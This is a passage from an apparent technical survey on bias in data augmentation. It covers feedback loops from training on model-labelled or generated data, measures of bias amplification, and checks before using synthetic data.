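Across 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 223 on ImageNet, neither measure predicted accuracy well by itself. Among augmentations that scored similarly on one measure, accuracy generally rose with the other. Unrealistic images can therefore be useful. Rotating half the CIFAR-10 images by 45 degrees had an affinity below −15 points, yet training with these rotations raised accuracy by more than 2 points.

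Both measures are averages over the whole dataset, so they can hide a transformation that works badly for one class. Computing affinity for each class would help, but it could point to the wrong class. For example, cropping images of cars would lower affinity for cars, but the model might lose accuracy on wheels instead. A developer should also check which wrong labels the model gives to the transformed images. If it labels many cropped cars as wheels, both classes need attention.

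Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also found that switching an augmentation off partway through training could raise accuracy, and sometimes made a harmful augmentation helpful. Translation and chest-scan models similarly benefited from finishing training on real data. But Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured only overall accuracy, and a few extra training passes with milder crops did not help the affected ImageNet classes.

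### Repeated rounds of training on model output

A small bias can grow if each model's output becomes training data for the next. Machine translation has long had this problem. Google researchers began watermarking their system's translations to keep them out of later training data, according to the 2022 preprint of *Data Feedback Loops*.

Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out when such growth stays limited. In their setting, each round adds $h$ examples labelled by people and $k$ labelled by the current model, and the next model trains on everything collected so far. Suppose that a model's bias never exceeds that of its training data by more than $\delta$. If $b$ is the excess bias of the training data in the long run, the model's labels have an excess of at most $b+\delta$ and the human labels have none, so

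$$b \le \frac{k}{h+k}\,(b+\delta), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad b+\delta \le \frac{h+k}{h}\,\delta = \frac{\delta}{1-m}$$

where $m$ is the model-labelled fraction of the new data. The total amplification is at most $2\delta$ when models label half the new examples and $5\delta$ when they label 80%. With no new human labels, there is no such limit.

The size of $\delta$ depends on how the model chooses its answers. If two thirds of the health workers in a set of photographs are nurses, and nurses and doctors look exactly alike, a model that always gives the most likely answer labels everyone a nurse. Adding one of its labels for each original label raises the share of nurse labels from 67% to 83%. A model that answers "nurse" at random two thirds of the time keeps the share at 67% but makes more mistakes.

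In an image set where half the pictures were dogs, the share of "dog" predictions rose by only 0.3 to 0.8 points over 90 rounds, and accuracy improved because the dataset grew. In photographs of activities where 70% of the people were women, the first model predicted women 90% of the time, and this rose to 95% after 16 rounds. With half the new labels coming from models, the long-run upper limit is 40 points above the true share, or 110%, so it doesn't rule out any outcome.

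The third experiment used GPT-2, an early language model, to complete sentences, with models writing 80% of the new text. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks per output rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with a form of sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The beam-search figure exceeded the theoretical limit, which was possible because beam search doesn't meet the limit's conditions. The smaller rise with sampling fits the back-translation results, where sampling avoided the large drop in COMET that beam search caused. Deliberately overfitting the model brought the final count down to 0.8, but the model's text became less coherent and copied more of the training data.

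The theory assumes that the inputs stay natural and that people keep supplying labels. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) dropped both assumptions in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, training each classifier on generated images labelled by the previous classifier. On coloured digits, accuracy fell by 10 to 15 points over 40 generations, and differences between groups widened. The decline was usually faster when each image generator was also trained on the previous generator's output. In a set of celebrity portraits, the minority gender group eventually disappeared from the generated images.

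The original imbalance didn't reliably predict which group or class would become dominant. One chain of digit generators drifted towards shapes resembling an 8, which made the class of digits from 5 upwards dominant but left the balance of colours mostly unchanged.

Replacing half the generated data with real data slowed the decline. Wyllie and colleagues also tried building each training batch with similar numbers of examples from every combination of class and group. This made most of the classifiers fairer, but it failed on a face dataset with seven racial categories because the first generator had produced too few usable faces from six of them.

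Proskurina and colleagues repeated their biography experiment for five rounds. In one version, they had the model continue the openings of real biographies, then trained it further on the text it generated. Its gender gap rose from 13.2 to 19.4 points. When they instead trained the model further on human-written biographies, the gap stayed between 11.3 and 12.6 points. The increase therefore seems to come from the generated text rather than the extra training.

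In a second version, which generated biographies from three examples, the gap did not grow steadily. It rose to 18.8 points after two rounds and then fell to 13.5. By then, the model's accuracy had dropped from 80.1% to 71.7%, and its score on a general knowledge test was no better than guessing, so the smaller gap was hardly an improvement. The figures for individual professions are also erratic. In the first version, the gap for fashion and other models went from 6.6 points in men's favour to 21.4 in women's favour, then to 23.6 in men's favour one round later.

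### Measures of bias amplification

In one dataset of labelled photographs, 67% of the cooking images showed women, but a model trained on it predicted women in 84% of cooking images. An early measure, from Zhao and colleagues in 2017, averages such differences over all labels, counting only the groups associated with each label in the data.

*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) found several faults in this measure. It treats a group as associated with a label if the group makes up more than an equal share of that label's examples (more than half when there are two groups). In one image set, 56% of the people pictured with ovens were men, so the measure associated ovens with men. But men made up 71% of the people overall, so ovens were in fact associated with women. When the model strengthened the association with women, the measure recorded a reduction in bias.

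The measure also mixes two kinds of error. A model may predict a keyboard because it sees a man, or predict a man because it sees a keyboard. Wang and Russakovsky therefore proposed measuring each direction separately. For the effect of group $a$ on label $t$, their formula is equivalent to

$$\text{amplification} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|\,|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{a,t} \sigma_{at}\,\big[P(\hat{t}\mid a) - P(t\mid a)\big]$$

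where $|\mathcal{A}|$ and $|\mathcal{T}|$ are the numbers of groups and labels, $\hat{t}$ is the model's prediction, and $\sigma_{at}$ is 1 if $a$ and $t$ occur together more often than chance in the data and −1 otherwise. Suppose 30 of 40 women and 10 of 40 men in a test set are painting, and the model labels 36 women and 4 men as painting. The women's rate is 0.15 too high and the men's 0.15 too low, which gives an amplification of 0.15.

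A value of zero means the model is as biased as its data, not that it is unbiased. The formula can also fail on balanced data. If men and women paint equally often, every $\sigma_{at}$ is −1, and the same two errors cancel out. *DPA* (2024) reports that no earlier measure could distinguish an increase in bias from a decrease here, and proposes one that can.

Small technical choices can change the result. Wang and Russakovsky adjusted one model's threshold for predicting "man" so that it predicted men as often as they appeared. This alone reduced the older measure from 0.040 to 0.001. They also warn that repeated training runs with nearly identical accuracy can differ considerably in fairness, so a single run is weak evidence.

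The baseline is the most important choice when measuring whether augmentation amplifies a bias. If generated photographs raise the share of women among cooks from 70% to 80% and the model then predicts 80%, it amplifies the bias of the real data but not that of its enlarged training set. In an extreme case, when Wyllie and colleagues scored each classifier against the previous one's labels, accuracy was close to 100% and the groups appeared to be treated almost equally. A fair comparison uses real labels and includes the same model trained without augmentation.

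### Checks before using augmented data

The most important check is a test on natural data, with separate results for each group. Small groups make this difficult. If a model gets 60% of 50 photographs right, the 95% confidence interval extends about 14 points in each direction. Narrowing it to 3 points in each direction takes about 1,000 photographs per group.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest filling the gap with generated test images. Their synthetic test set ranked ten patient groups in the same order as a large real one, and for the smallest groups it gave more accurate scores than a small real test set. But the generator had trained on about 72% of the images from which they drew both real test sets, an advantage that a hospital with little data would lack. Generated test images can also share the faults of generated training images.

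A developer should also vary the amount of synthetic data while keeping the real data fixed, and repeat each setting with several random seeds. The amount that gives the best average performance may not be the best for the worst-off group. The comparison should include models trained on real data alone, on real data with extra weight on minority examples, and on synthetic data followed by real data.

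The generator needs its own audit, done separately for each group. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) studies language models that produce table rows from 80 examples, some of which an attacker has biased against one group. In data on criminal defendants, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the generated and real data rose from 0.258 to 0.405 as the attacker biased more of the examples. However, a developer with only 80 real rows would have too little data to detect this change reliably. Comparing labels and outcomes within each group is more informative than an overall distance like this one, but it also needs enough real examples.

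People should then judge a sample of the model's output without knowing which version produced it, because automatic scores can be misleading, as they were for some back-translation systems. Raters also need a source sentence or a reliable diagnosis to compare the output with, since a scan can look realistic and still show the wrong disease.
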